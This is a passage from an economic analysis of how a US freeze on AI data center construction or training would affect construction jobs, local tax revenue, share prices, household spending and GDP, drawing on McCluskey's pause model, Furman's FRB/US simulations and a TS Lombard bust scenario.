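Planning for new projects may already be slowing. *Commercial pullback led to lower construction planning in October* (Obando, 2026) reports that the Dodge Momentum Index, which measures nonresidential projects entering planning, fell by 9 percent in October, partly because of weaker data center planning. That is only one month's figure. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, told Peck that approved projects would sustain the boom for "the next few quarters".

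### Stopping permits or stopping sites

A government could freeze construction in two ways. A permit freeze would forbid new sites but let builders finish the ones they had started. A stop order would halt work at every site at once, as Sanders's bill would.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose every data center takes 19 months to build, spending is even over that time, and developers had been starting new sites at a steady rate. Under a permit freeze, the share of construction spending that remained would fall in a straight line:

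| Time since the freeze began | Permit freeze | Stop order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 68% | 0% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0% |
| 18 months | 5% | 0% |

If construction otherwise continued at October's rate of $105 billion a year, a permit freeze would stop about $33 billion of it in the first year and $94 billion in the second, while a stop order would stop all $105 billion in each year. A one-year permit freeze would also reduce construction after it ended, because few sites would be under way and builders would need time to start new ones.

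The actual decline under a permit freeze would probably be slower at first. Starts have been rising quickly, so many sites still have most of their construction ahead of them. Delays would prolong the work further. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. Contractors with data center work had 11.5 months of work lined up in October, according to Contractor's *ABC Construction Backlog Falls to 8.1 Months in October* (2026).

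The decline would be this slow only if owners could equip the buildings they finish. If the government banned new chips everywhere from the first day, few companies would pay to complete a building that had to stay empty, so a permit freeze would have nearly the same effect as a stop order.

### Jobs at stake

US statistical agencies do not publish a count of workers who build data centers, so the number must be estimated. At the start of June, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs that these jobs had increased by 212,000 since 2022 and were growing by about 9,000 a month. At that pace, the increase would have reached nearly 260,000 by the end of October. The estimate does not include people who were already building data centers in 2022.

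A second estimate uses construction spending per job. Construction employed 8.328 million people in January 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in Construction Citizen's *AGC's Data DIGest* (2026). Dividing September's total construction spending by that number gives about $260,000 of annual spending per job. At that ratio, $105 billion of data center construction would support about 400,000 jobs. The true number may be lower because data centers contain a lot of costly electrical and cooling equipment that takes relatively few people to install.

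A stop order would put roughly 260,000 to 400,000 construction jobs at risk, or 3 to 5 percent of the industry. One estimate of the jobs lost in an AI market bust is about 800,000, two to three times as many, but a bust would also destroy jobs through lower share prices and tighter credit. Under a permit freeze, the same construction jobs would disappear over about a year and a half, at 14,000 to 21,000 a month.

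Factories that supply the sites would lose work too. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What’s Powering the Job Market*, finds that four industries that sell to data centers and utilities account for essentially all of this year's net job growth in construction and manufacturing. Three are branches of construction, and the fourth makes electrical equipment and appliances.

Few of the lost jobs would have been permanent. Meta expects its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to employ about 5,000 people during construction and 500 afterward, according to Salon's *The double-edged sword of AI data centers*. A Texas site with 1,500 builders will employ about 100 people once it is built. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, likewise finds that some sites employ fewer than a tenth as many people after construction as during it. Builders know that each job will end,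 but they expect to move on to another site, which a freeze would prevent.

### Finding other work

Construction firms often complain that they cannot find enough workers, which suggests that laid-off data center builders would soon be hired elsewhere. Ma (2026) reports in *The U.S. construction industry’s need for labor is soaring* that 92 percent of construction firms that were hiring had trouble finding qualified people. Associated Builders and Contractors calculated that the industry would need to attract 349,000 additional workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027, according to Bisnow's *Data Centers, Immigration Action Add To Construction Labor Shortage*.

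Those numbers are a poor guide to the effects of a freeze. They come from a forecast of construction spending that includes data centers, so a freeze would remove some of the vacancies along with the jobs. The industry also adds far fewer workers than such forecasts call for. Employment rose by 44,000 over the year to January 2026, according to Construction Citizen. About 481,000 construction workers were unemployed on average in 2025, even as data center companies struggled to fill jobs, according to ThinkSet, a consulting firm's magazine. If none of the workers it laid off found other work, a stop order would raise that number by 50 to 85 percent.

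The shortage is mainly of skilled tradespeople, especially electricians. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers wants to bring more than 100,000 electricians into the trade for data centers alone, according to *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the think tank CSIS. Electricians would probably find work fastest after a freeze, because utilities and power plants need them too. Workers who pour concrete or put up steel would depend more on demand for other buildings.

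Demand for other private nonresidential building is weak. It would have to grow by about 15 percent to replace $105 billion of data center construction, which would reverse roughly all of last year's decline. Contractors without data center work had 7.6 months of work lined up in October, down from 8.3 a month earlier, according to *Contractor*. Associated Builders and Contractors attributes the drop to worsening prospects for the 88 percent of contractors with no data center contracts, Obando's *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (2026) reports. If a lack of workers were the main constraint on these firms, their backlogs would be growing.

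Data centers take some workers away from other builders. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that data centers push up wages in the skilled trades and raise the cost of homes and business premises. Building costs in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas rose by more than 7 percent in a year, against a national average of 3.9 percent, according to Oxford Economics. A freeze would ease that pressure, and some projects that are now too expensive would become worthwhile.

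Lower interest rates would help more, especially in housing. Thirty-year mortgage rates were nearly 7 percent in September, and inflation-adjusted housing investment was 18 percent below its 2021 peak (Ma, 2026, *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone*). AI companies have been borrowing heavily with little regard for the cost. If a freeze ended that borrowing and rates fell, home building could take on many of the workers. It would need to grow by about 12 percent to replace all the lost spending.

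Even then, the new work would not start immediately. Brandsaas and colleagues note that other commercial projects take roughly a year to get from plan to construction, about as long as data centers do, and that developers abandon 46 percent of these other projects. After a stop order, many workers could face about a year of unemployment or lower-paid work. A permit freeze would give other industries most of that year to prepare.

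Laid-off builders would also take longer to find work because data center construction clusters in places such as Virginia and Texas. In the Kansas City area, construction jobs grew by 9.3 percent in 2025 while the area overall lost about 3,600 jobs, and data centers were a major reason for the growth, according to The Beacon, a local news site. A stop order there would put builders out of work in a job market where little else is growing. Some builders already travel from site to site, but others would have to move or wait for local work.

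### Local taxes

During a construction freeze, counties could still tax existing data centers but would lose the revenue they expected from new ones. The loss would most hurt counties that had already borrowed for roads or schools because they expected revenue from a project now on hold.

Existing tax revenue could also shrink. Some counties, including Loudoun County in northern Virginia, tax the computers inside data centers as well as the buildings. Computers lose taxable value quickly as they age, but owners normally offset the loss by installing new ones. If a freeze banned upgrades, as Sanders's bill would, the tax base would decline each year. A county that relied heavily on these taxes would have to raise other taxes or cut services.

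States that exempt data centers from sales tax would lose less sales tax revenue in a freeze, since they collect little when a company buys servers. Virginia's exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings. A freeze would not recover that money, because companies would not be buying the equipment.

### Storm's warning about a moratorium

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, thinks the damage from a moratorium would spread well beyond construction. He told Salon that the gains from AI go mostly to the richest Americans, through rising share prices and high pay in technology and finance. These people also account for much of the growth in consumer spending. If a moratorium brought down share prices, they would spend less, and workers in restaurants, hotels and other leisure businesses would lose their jobs.

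Storm expects the spending on chips and data centers never to pay for itself. He calls the growth strategy built on it unsustainable and does not conclude that the boom should continue. If he is right, share prices and construction will fall even without a moratorium, and a freeze would mainly bring those losses forward. A moratorium would cost more if he is wrong about the returns, because it would interrupt a boom that could have lasted. His argument about household spending holds in either case.

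## Share prices and household spending

The damage Storm predicts depends on how far a freeze would lower share prices and how much households would cut spending for each dollar they lost. Economists have estimated the spending response many times. The most direct estimate of the fall in share prices comes from a private investor's model of a two-year AI pause, and several of its assumptions are hard to accept.

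### Why share prices would fall

A share entitles its owner to a slice of a company's future profits. If those profits grow at a steady rate and the company pays them all out, then:

price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is the return on safe bonds plus a risk premium, the extra return investors want for holding something that might lose value. Suppose a company will earn $4 per share next year, and investors expect its profits to grow by 5 percent a year and require a 9 percent return. Each share is then worth $4 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or $100.

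A freeze could wipe out profits while it lasts and slow their growth afterward. It could also raise the risk premium, because investors would have seen that governments were willing to stop an industry.

| Effect of the freeze | New price | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of profits lost, then back to the old path | $93 | 7% |
| Growth slows from 5 to 4 percent for good | $80 | 20% |
| Risk premium rises by one percentage point for good | $80 | 20% |
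| Slower growth and a higher risk premium | $67 | 33% |

Losing all profit for two years lowers share prices less than a small but permanent drop in growth. Lower interest rates would raise share prices. If a freeze reduced borrowing by AI companies and the return on safe bonds fell by one percentage point, that fall would cancel out the higher risk premium.

The losses would also depend on what the government froze. In a construction freeze, chipmakers would immediately lose their American data-center customers. The companies that own existing data centers would keep their customers and stop spending heavily on chips, and they could probably raise prices because nobody could add capacity. In a training freeze, AI laboratories would save the cost of training, but rivals would have time to catch up with their best models. An operating freeze would eliminate most current AI revenue.

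### How much of the market depends on AI

In October 2026, 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, according to Bianco (2026, *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*). The list, from Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan, has 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Of the earlier booms Bianco compares, only nineteenth-century railroads reached a larger share of the market.

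Much of that value would survive a freeze. The list counts each company's whole value, and utilities would still sell electricity to homes and factories.

The S&P 500 reached a record on October 6 and had lost about 5 percent by November 17, according to Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026). The Nasdaq, an index with more technology companies, had lost about 11 percent.

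Shares were still expensive by past standards. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, by the Atlanta Federal Reserve economists Mitra and Rapach (2026), finds that share prices had approached their highest level since the dot-com boom, relative to companies' average profits over several years. A 5 percent fall lowers that ratio only slightly. Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics, wrote in June that calling the market a bubble would be an overstatement but that "the warning signs are accumulating" (Fortune, 2026). He thinks AI shares have risen partly because index funds must buy more of them as they become a larger part of the index.

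### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of how an international AI pause would affect share prices. He was worried about his own investments, which include many AI-related shares, and wanted to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. He expects to support a pause when it becomes politically feasible, and has donated to groups that are preparing for one.

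In his scenario, governments conclude in late 2027 that AI is a little more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Starting in January 2028, an international agency enforces two years of strict limits on data centers above a threshold, which is set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. AI progress slows to a fifth of its normal speed, and other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent because regulators cannot perfectly separate it from AI.

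This scenario is closest to a training freeze. Spending on training falls by 90 percent at first, but the idle chips become cheaper to rent, so companies use more of them for inference. Investors expect training to resume in 2030 under moderate regulation that limits AI progress to half its unrestricted speed.

McCluskey also assumes that interest rates would be about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause, compared with 11 percent without any AI regulation. In his scenario, robotics continues almost as before, because he thinks existing AI is nearly good enough for useful robots and that a pause would free up resources to build them.

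In the middle version of the model, the S&P 500 falls 27.8 percent at once and is still 17.6 percent lower after a year. The values below are his guesses for 2028, just before the pause.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Leading AI laboratories | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
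| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

Shares in companies outside AI fall 12 percent and recover almost all of the loss within a year. McCluskey expects markets to overreact briefly, partly because of margin calls. When share prices fall, brokers demand some of their money back from people who borrowed to buy shares, which forces those people to sell other shares too.

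He then changes one assumption at a time to see how the immediate fall in the S&P 500 responds:

| Assumption | Mildest case | Middle case | Most severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much economic growth depends on AI | −22.5% | −27.8% | −31.8% |
| How much AI's value depends on new training | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
| Growth in computing power without a pause | −24.1% | −27.8% | −30.8% |
| Strictness of regulation after the pause | −24.5% | −27.8% | −30.3% |
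| Length of the pause (1, 2 or 4 years) | −27.5% | −27.8% | −29.6% |
| How many easy tasks are left for AI to take on | −27.1% | −27.8% | −28.4% |

The fall is 18.9 percent if growth depends little on AI and AI's value depends little on new training, and 35.9 percent if both dependencies are strong.

### Why a shorter pause costs almost as much

A one-year pause costs shareholders 27.5 percent, almost the same as a two-year pause. The most likely explanation is that investors in the model care mostly about the regulation they expect afterward. The revenue figures fit this explanation, since less than half a percent of the lost revenue falls within the pause itself. Compared with no pause, AI companies earn about $1.8 trillion less in 2028 and 2029 and about $541 trillion less from 2030 through 2040.

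If that is right, a government could protect shareholders better by making a believable promise about the rules after a freeze than by shortening the freeze. Sanders's bill would not reassure investors in this way, because it has no end date and requires lasting controls on AI.

The model's other results complicate this explanation. Share prices still fall by 24.5 percent when regulation allows 75 percent of unrestricted progress. Extending the trend to 100 percent, meaning no regulation after the pause, gives a fall of roughly 21 percent. Some of that would be temporary panic, since about 10 points of the original 27.8 percent fall are recovered within a year. But share prices in the model seem to fall a long way almost regardless of how long the pause lasts or what follows it. This may have more to do with how the model converts lost revenue into share prices than with how investors would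 behave.

### Weaknesses of the model

The model gives an "implied" loss of $839 trillion in the value of AI companies. This is impossible, because the four AI sectors are worth only $37 trillion before the pause and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The percentage falls must therefore come from some other part of the calculation.

The $839 trillion is 7.5 times the model's estimate of the present value of lost AI revenue, $112 trillion. Present value is the total of future sums, discounted for delay. Investors sometimes value a fast-growing company at several times its annual revenue because they expect more revenue in later years. If McCluskey applied such a multiple to revenue that already covered 13 years, he counted revenue from later years twice. Revenue also overstates what shareholders lose, because companies pay staff, suppliers and electricity bills out of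 it.

The most important assumption is that investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040 if nobody restricted AI. AI revenue would then be about $200 trillion, roughly six times the whole US economy today. McCluskey says this reflects what he thinks markets would predict in 2028 more than his own forecast. A freeze can only erase expected growth that is already included in share prices, and there is little sign that today's prices include growth this fast. In September, lenders were still offering thirty-year mortgages at about 7 percent, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected interest rates of 11 percent in 2029. A freeze in today's market would therefore probably cost shareholders less than one in the 2028 scenario.

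McCluskey also assumes that the market is not a bubble. If it is, a freeze could set off a larger fall than he predicts, because prices would have further to drop. But the freeze would cause less of the loss, because shares would eventually have fallen anyway. For example, if a freeze cut share prices by 40 percent, and they would have fallen by 30 percent within two years without it, the freeze would add only 10 percentage points to the loss and bring the rest forward.

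Some readers of McCluskey's analysis objected that it treats the stock market as if it were the economy. One argued that investors who sell AI shares would put the money into the next most promising companies, noting that several former favorites had fallen while AI shares were rising. Over a longer period, this reader added, real investment and workers would follow.

The model includes only part of this shift, since shares outside AI return to their starting prices but never rise above them. If they were 10 percent higher after a year, the S&P 500 would be down by about 12.5 percent rather than 17.6 percent. Lower interest rates would make such a gain more likely. Investors as a group still could not avoid all of the loss by switching, because someone has to buy every share they sell, and buyers would pay less for a company with worse prospects.

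Despite these faults, a fall of about 28 percent is not outlandish. Mitra and Rapach count five falls of more than 25 percent since the mid-twentieth century, and Deloitte assumes a 35 percent fall in its scenario for an AI bust. McCluskey has AI sectors losing 43 percent as a group and other companies losing 12 percent. With those losses, an index that is 49 percent AI, as today's is, would fall by 27 percent.

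### What share prices reveal about a freeze

Share prices should react to news about a possible freeze long before a law takes effect, because investors trade on probabilities. The expected reaction is the change in the probability of a freeze times the loss a freeze would cause. Suppose a freeze would cut the S&P 500 by 28 percent, and a news report raises its probability from 1 to 3 percent. The index should fall by about 0.6 percent, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement.

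Chipmakers' share prices would give a clearer signal. If a freeze would cut chipmakers' value by 56 percent, the same report should lower their shares by about 1.1 percent. A researcher could remove most of the effect of other economic news by comparing that day's change in their shares with the change for companies that have little to do with AI.

The introduction of Sanders's bill in March is a poor test even with this method. Few investors can have expected it to pass, so share prices could have moved little even if a freeze would be very costly. House Democrats' call for a moratorium in November is also a poor test, because investors were already nervous for other reasons.

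The autumn fall was larger, but it had other causes. Hatzius wrote in late October that concerns about whether the AI investment boom could last had intensified in recent weeks (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Marketplace also points to scandals involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The Nasdaq lost about twice as much as the S&P 500, which suggests that a shock to AI would hurt technology shares far more than others, as McCluskey assumes. The fall is weak evidence of how large the loss from a freeze would be, because investors were worrying more about profits and financing than about a government shutdown of the industry.

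In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn writes that expectations for AI could fall because companies run short of financing or because investors come to expect different policies. Either would lower share prices and then consumer spending.

McCluskey wrote in May that debate over a pause could well move AI shares within a year, and he was selling 1 to 2 percent of his own AI holdings each week.

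### How much less households would spend

When their shares rise, households feel richer and save less of their income. When shares fall, they become more cautious. Economists call this the wealth effect, and they estimate it with a simple multiplication:

change in yearly spending = change in share wealth × spending per dollar of wealth

In Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), Chinn estimates how much household spending would fall after an early November drop in share prices that wiped out about $3 trillion of wealth in roughly a week. He assumes that households cut their spending by 2.6 cents for each dollar they lose, which gives a reduction of about $80 billion, or less than half a percent of the $22.5 trillion that Americans spend in a year. He calls that a small reduction, though it would be much more noticeable if share prices also stopped growing as they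 had before.

Estimates of the spending response differ by a factor of about four:

| Estimate | Spending per dollar of share wealth |
|---|---|
| RSM, a consulting firm | 1.2 to 1.7 cents |
| Federal Reserve economists Beach, Gamber and Moran, for 2019 | 2.6 cents |
| Bigot and Espic, according to Chinn | 2.7 cents |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 cents |
| Oxford Economics | 5 cents |

The effect of share prices on household spending is hard to measure because good economic news raises both. If Americans buy more cars after the market rises, the reason may be that they expect higher wages. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing local areas. When the national market rises, places whose residents own more shares gain more wealth. Employment and pay then rise in those places in businesses that serve local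 customers, but not in businesses that sell their goods elsewhere. One would expect this pattern if residents were spending their gains nearby.

In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, Banque de France economists Bigot and Espic (2026) use national data from 1990 to 2019 to estimate how spending responds each quarter to changes in income, government benefits, household credit, unemployment and the S&P 500. They also estimate a long-run relationship between spending, income and wealth, and assume that spending gradually returns to it after a shock. For the long-run relationship, they separate the richest 20 percent of households from the rest, because rich households spend less of each extra dollar.

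The S&P 500 rose by around 80 percent in the three years to the end of 2025. By one estimate, growing wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1 percent rise in consumer spending in 2025, and was contributing nearly as much to spending growth as it did just before the 2008 financial crisis.

Other estimates of the recent boost are lower. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs attributes 0.4 percentage points of consumer spending growth over the past year, or 0.25 percent of GDP, to gains in AI-related wealth. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, estimates that wealth effects added only 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2025. Goldman's estimate is lower than Bigot and Espic's partly because it counts only wealth gains from AI, while theirs counts all gains in household wealth. If the boost was smaller, a fall in share prices would also do less harm.

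The highest figure in the table, 5 cents, is from Oxford Economics and appears in *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy* (Ma, 2025). The middle estimates, from 2.6 to 3.2 cents, are the safest to use because economists using different methods got similar answers.

### Applying the estimates to a freeze

McCluskey's percentage losses, applied to the shares American households own now, are a better starting point for estimating the effect on spending than his dollar losses. The dollar losses are based on the share values he expects in 2028 and include shares that foreigners own. In mid-2026, households held about $61 trillion of shares, according to RSM. That figure is still a reasonable guide, because the market rose over the summer and then gave up some of the gain.

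A fall of 27.8 percent would cost households:

$61 trillion × 0.278 ≈ $17 trillion

At 2.7 cents per dollar, they would reduce their spending by:

$17 trillion × 0.027 ≈ $460 billion a year

The $460 billion fall in household spending is about 2 percent of consumer spending, or 1.4 percent of GDP. It is roughly four times the $110 billion direct loss from ending above-trend investment in data centers. The $17 trillion is lost wealth rather than lost output, and it affects GDP only through the change in spending. GDP would at first fall by somewhat less than $460 billion, because some of the goods households stopped buying would have been imported.

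Mitra and Rapach make a more detailed version of this calculation. They combine data on what households own, how much of it is in shares, and how strongly households respond to a change in share wealth. They find that the response of total spending has become stronger over time. They then test falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500 and project drops in spending that are "sizable by historical standards". The simple formula gives the following results for their three cases and for McCluskey's two figures, as a percentage of consumer spending:

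| Fall in share prices | Loss of household wealth | At 1.5 cents | At 2.7 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6% (McCluskey, after one year) | $11 trillion | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 25% | $15 trillion | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| 27.8% (McCluskey, immediate) | $17 trillion | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 35% | $21 trillion | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 50% | $31 trillion | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.8% |

In Econbrowser's *What If?*, Chinn estimates that a fall in share prices like the one that began in 2000 would reduce spending by about 1.9 percent if households cut 3 cents per dollar of lost wealth, and by about 3 percent if they cut 5 cents.

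The estimate that households cut spending by 5 cents for each dollar of lost share wealth spreads the cut over several years. If share prices partly recovered within a year of a freeze, as McCluskey expects, many households would never make the full cut. The 17.6 percent fall in share prices in his scenario corresponds to a spending cut of about $290 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of GDP. For a training freeze like the one he describes, a reasonable range is $290 billion to $460 billion a year. The lower end is more likely if the freeze happened soon, before share prices reflected expectations of much faster growth.

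A 2 percent cut in consumer spending would slow growth without necessarily causing a recession. Consumer spending grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Spread over two years, the cut would reduce yearly growth in spending to about 1.5 percent, while the same cut within a single year would leave it close to zero. Chinn found that the share-price losses of early November would not make GDP shrink by themselves, but warned that a disorderly fall in prices would also create uncertainty, which reduces spending further.

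Jeffrey Korzenik, the chief economist of Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told Marketplace that a big fall in the market could also make companies less willing to invest, even manufacturers with no connection to AI. He thinks only a serious decline would have much effect.

A freeze could slow the economy even if share prices merely stopped rising. Chinn calculated in the summer that if real household wealth did not grow in 2026, spending growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower. It had grown by 5 percent in 2025, and spending had come to depend on such gains, as he explains in Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026).

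Some of that support may disappear even without a freeze. Hatzius expects the boost from AI wealth to shrink over the next year, gradually if share prices hold up and more sharply if AI shares keep falling. A freeze in late 2027 might therefore remove a smaller boost than a freeze today would.

### Who would lose

More than half of American households own shares, compared with fewer than 30 percent in the mid-1980s, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Has Broader Stock Market Participation Changed How Interest Rates Affect the Economy?* (2026). Many own only a small amount, through a retirement account. RSM finds that the richest 20 percent of households own about $53 trillion of the $61 trillion in shares that households own, or 87 percent. If share prices fell 27.8 percent, the richest 20 percent would lose almost $15 trillion and the other 80 percent would lose about $2 trillion.

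This concentration reduces the total effect on spending. A family that loses $10,000 in retirement savings may cancel a vacation, while a billionaire who loses $10 million may change nothing. Beach, Gamber and Moran estimate that the spending response fell from 3.4 cents per dollar in 2000 to 2.6 cents in 2019. According to Chinn, growing wealth inequality can explain the decline.

Chinn estimates that shares now make up 31 percent of American households' net worth, up from 26 percent in 2000. Each dollar lost reduces spending by less than it did during the dot-com crash, but the same percentage fall in share prices would wipe out far more dollars of wealth.

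People who own no shares could still lose their jobs if share prices fall. The local evidence supports Storm's warning about restaurants and hotels, because share wealth affects employment mainly in businesses that serve nearby customers. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that a 20 percent rise in share prices increases total US wages and salaries by at least 1.7 percent if the Federal Reserve does not raise interest rates in response. If a fall works the same way in reverse, a drop of 27.8 percent would reduce total pay by at least 2.4 percent unless the Federal Reserve cut rates to offset it.

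## The combined effect on output, jobs and credit

The losses from canceled construction, canceled server orders and lower share prices can't just be added together, because each one affects the others. A laid-off electrician spends less at local shops, which adds to the losses. But weaker demand also lets interest rates fall, which helps home buyers. Economists use models of the whole economy to estimate the net effect.

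### Multipliers and crowding out

When a freeze cancels a dollar of American work, the people who would have earned it cut their own spending. Suppose they would have spent 40 cents of it on American goods and services, and the sellers would have spent 40 percent of that in turn. The total loss is then:

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ $1.67

Economists call the ratio of the total loss to the direct loss the multiplier. A multiplier of 1.67 would turn the $110 billion direct loss from a construction freeze into a total loss of about $180 billion.

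Interest rates work in the other direction, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, usually lowers its interest rate when demand is weak. Mortgages and business loans then become cheaper, and families and companies go ahead with projects they had put off. During the boom, AI spending has discouraged other investment by pushing up interest rates, electricity prices and electricians' wages, an effect economists call crowding out.

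Other investment has room to recover. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. The difference is about $240 billion a year, more than twice the direct loss from a construction freeze. Housing and other buildings also use few imports, so spending on them would mostly add to domestic output. But AI probably caused only part of the decline, and a freeze would do little for office developers who can't find tenants.

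### Furman's simulation of the boom

Furman measures these effects with FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasts and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations, about 60 of them estimated from decades of data, and covers households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets.

He adds the above-trend data center spending to the model as a shock that starts in mid-2024 and reaches 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes 75 percent of that spending goes to imports, so about one percentage point of the 1.3 leaves the country. He leaves out any productivity gains.

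In the simulation, the Federal Reserve sets its interest rate by a rule based on inflation and the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. The rule is "inertial", meaning the rate changes gradually. In a common version, the central bank moves 15 percent of the remaining distance each quarter toward the rate implied by current conditions. It covers about half the distance in a year and nearly three-quarters in two years, so most of the help from lower rates would arrive well after a sudden shock.

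| Simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, to the third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Buildout and the stock market boom, so far | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Buildout alone, held at 1.6% of GDP, by end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Buildout alone, growing by another 0.5% of GDP a year, by end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

These results imply a multiplier of about one. The spending that stays in the country is 0.33 percent of GDP, and the total effect in the model is 0.3 percent. Extra spending by construction workers and their suppliers adds to GDP, but higher interest rates reduce it by about as much. The offset is this large because the boom came when the economy was already at full employment by the Federal Reserve's standards and inflation was above the Fed's target.

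Van Nieuwerburgh sees a much larger effect. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School, which reported that AI infrastructure was driving nearly all US growth by late 2025. In Furman's simulation, GDP without the buildout would be 0.3 percent lower after more than two years, a loss of less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. A loss that small could cause a recession only if the economy was barely growing already.

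### Running the boom in reverse

In FRB/US, rises and falls have almost symmetrical effects. Furman finds that if the data center boom ended and the AI-related gains in share prices disappeared, the effects would be roughly the negative of those in the table but would come faster. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. An economy that would have grown by 2 percent in both years would grow by 1.5 and then 1.75 percent, well short of a recession.

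The boom has lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points, so losing it would put roughly 500,000 people out of work.

Furman leaves open whether the predicted symmetry is correct, and he calls FRB/US "just one model, not the definitive truth". He also thinks the main danger lies in share prices, because the stock market has contributed about as much to GDP as the buildout.

A freeze gives further reasons for doubt. Companies spent more than two years hiring workers and expanding factories for the boom, but a stop order would idle those workers and factories at once. A company that suddenly goes bankrupt can leave all its suppliers unpaid at the same time, even if it added them one by one as it grew. People in Furman's simulation form their expectations from past patterns in the data, but real investors would react to the announcement of a freeze before its effects appeared there.

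Furman's estimate of the stock market effect, about 0.3 percent of GDP, is also small compared with McCluskey's scenario, in which the fall in household spending alone is worth 0.9 to 1.4 percent. Furman removes only the gains connected with AI, and lower interest rates offset part of the loss. McCluskey's scenario cuts the value of the whole market by 18 to 28 percent, and the spending estimate based on it includes no response from the Federal Reserve. Furman's reversal therefore fits a freeze that does not cause a broad sell-off.

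Chinn reaches a similar conclusion in Econbrowser without a full model. He reasons that if a dollar of investment and a dollar of imports have about the same multiplier, the end of the boom would have little net effect on GDP, because investment and imports would fall together. Most of the damage would then come through share prices. He calls it "a sort of consensus" that this would not make GDP shrink, though a disorderly fall in share prices could do more harm.

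### TS Lombard's bust

TS Lombard, an investment research firm, expects much worse. *AI崩盘终极推演*, a Chinese press report by 董, describes an October 2026 note by the firm's chief macro strategist, Dario Perkins, on how the boom could end in early 2028. In his scenario, the S&P 500 falls by 30 percent, technology shares fall by 40 percent, and shareholders lose about $20 trillion. GDP drops by about 2 percent, and the United States has a mild recession like those of 1990 and 2001. The International Monetary Fund's latest forecast contains almost the same estimate for GDP.

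| | Furman's reversal | TS Lombard's bust |
|---|---|---|
| When it starts | Now | Early 2028 |
| AI or technology investment lost | 1.3 to 1.6% of GDP | About 3% of GDP |
| Share prices | AI-related gains disappear | S&P 500 falls by 30% |
| GDP | About 0.75% lower in the second year | About 2% lower |
| Recession | No | Mild |
| Credit losses | No separate estimate | $125 billion to $190 billion |

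Differences in the size of the shock can explain most of the gap. TS Lombard expects technology investment to be 3 percentage points of GDP higher in early 2028 than in 2023, and assumes that all of this increase disappears. If three-quarters of the money would have gone abroad, the direct loss is 0.75 percent of GDP. If share prices fell 30 percent, American households would lose about $18 trillion. If they cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by about $490 billion, or 1.5 percent of GDP.

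0.75 percent + 1.5 percent ≈ 2.2 percent of GDP

TS Lombard may have used different assumptions to reach its 2 percent, but this calculation shows that a loss of that size doesn't require a financial crisis. About two-thirds of the loss comes from share prices. Whether Furman's estimate or TS Lombard's is more accurate depends mainly on how far the whole stock market would fall and how much larger the boom will be when it stops.

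The job estimates are harder to compare. TS Lombard estimates that the AI buildout has created about 500,000 jobs so far and expects the total to reach 800,000 by the end of 2027. Losing all 800,000 would raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, not counting the effects of any wider loss of business confidence. A 2 percent fall in GDP would probably cause larger job losses. In Furman's simulation, unemployment changes by about half as much as GDP, so a fall of that size would raise the unemployment rate by one percentage point, or roughly 1.7 million people.

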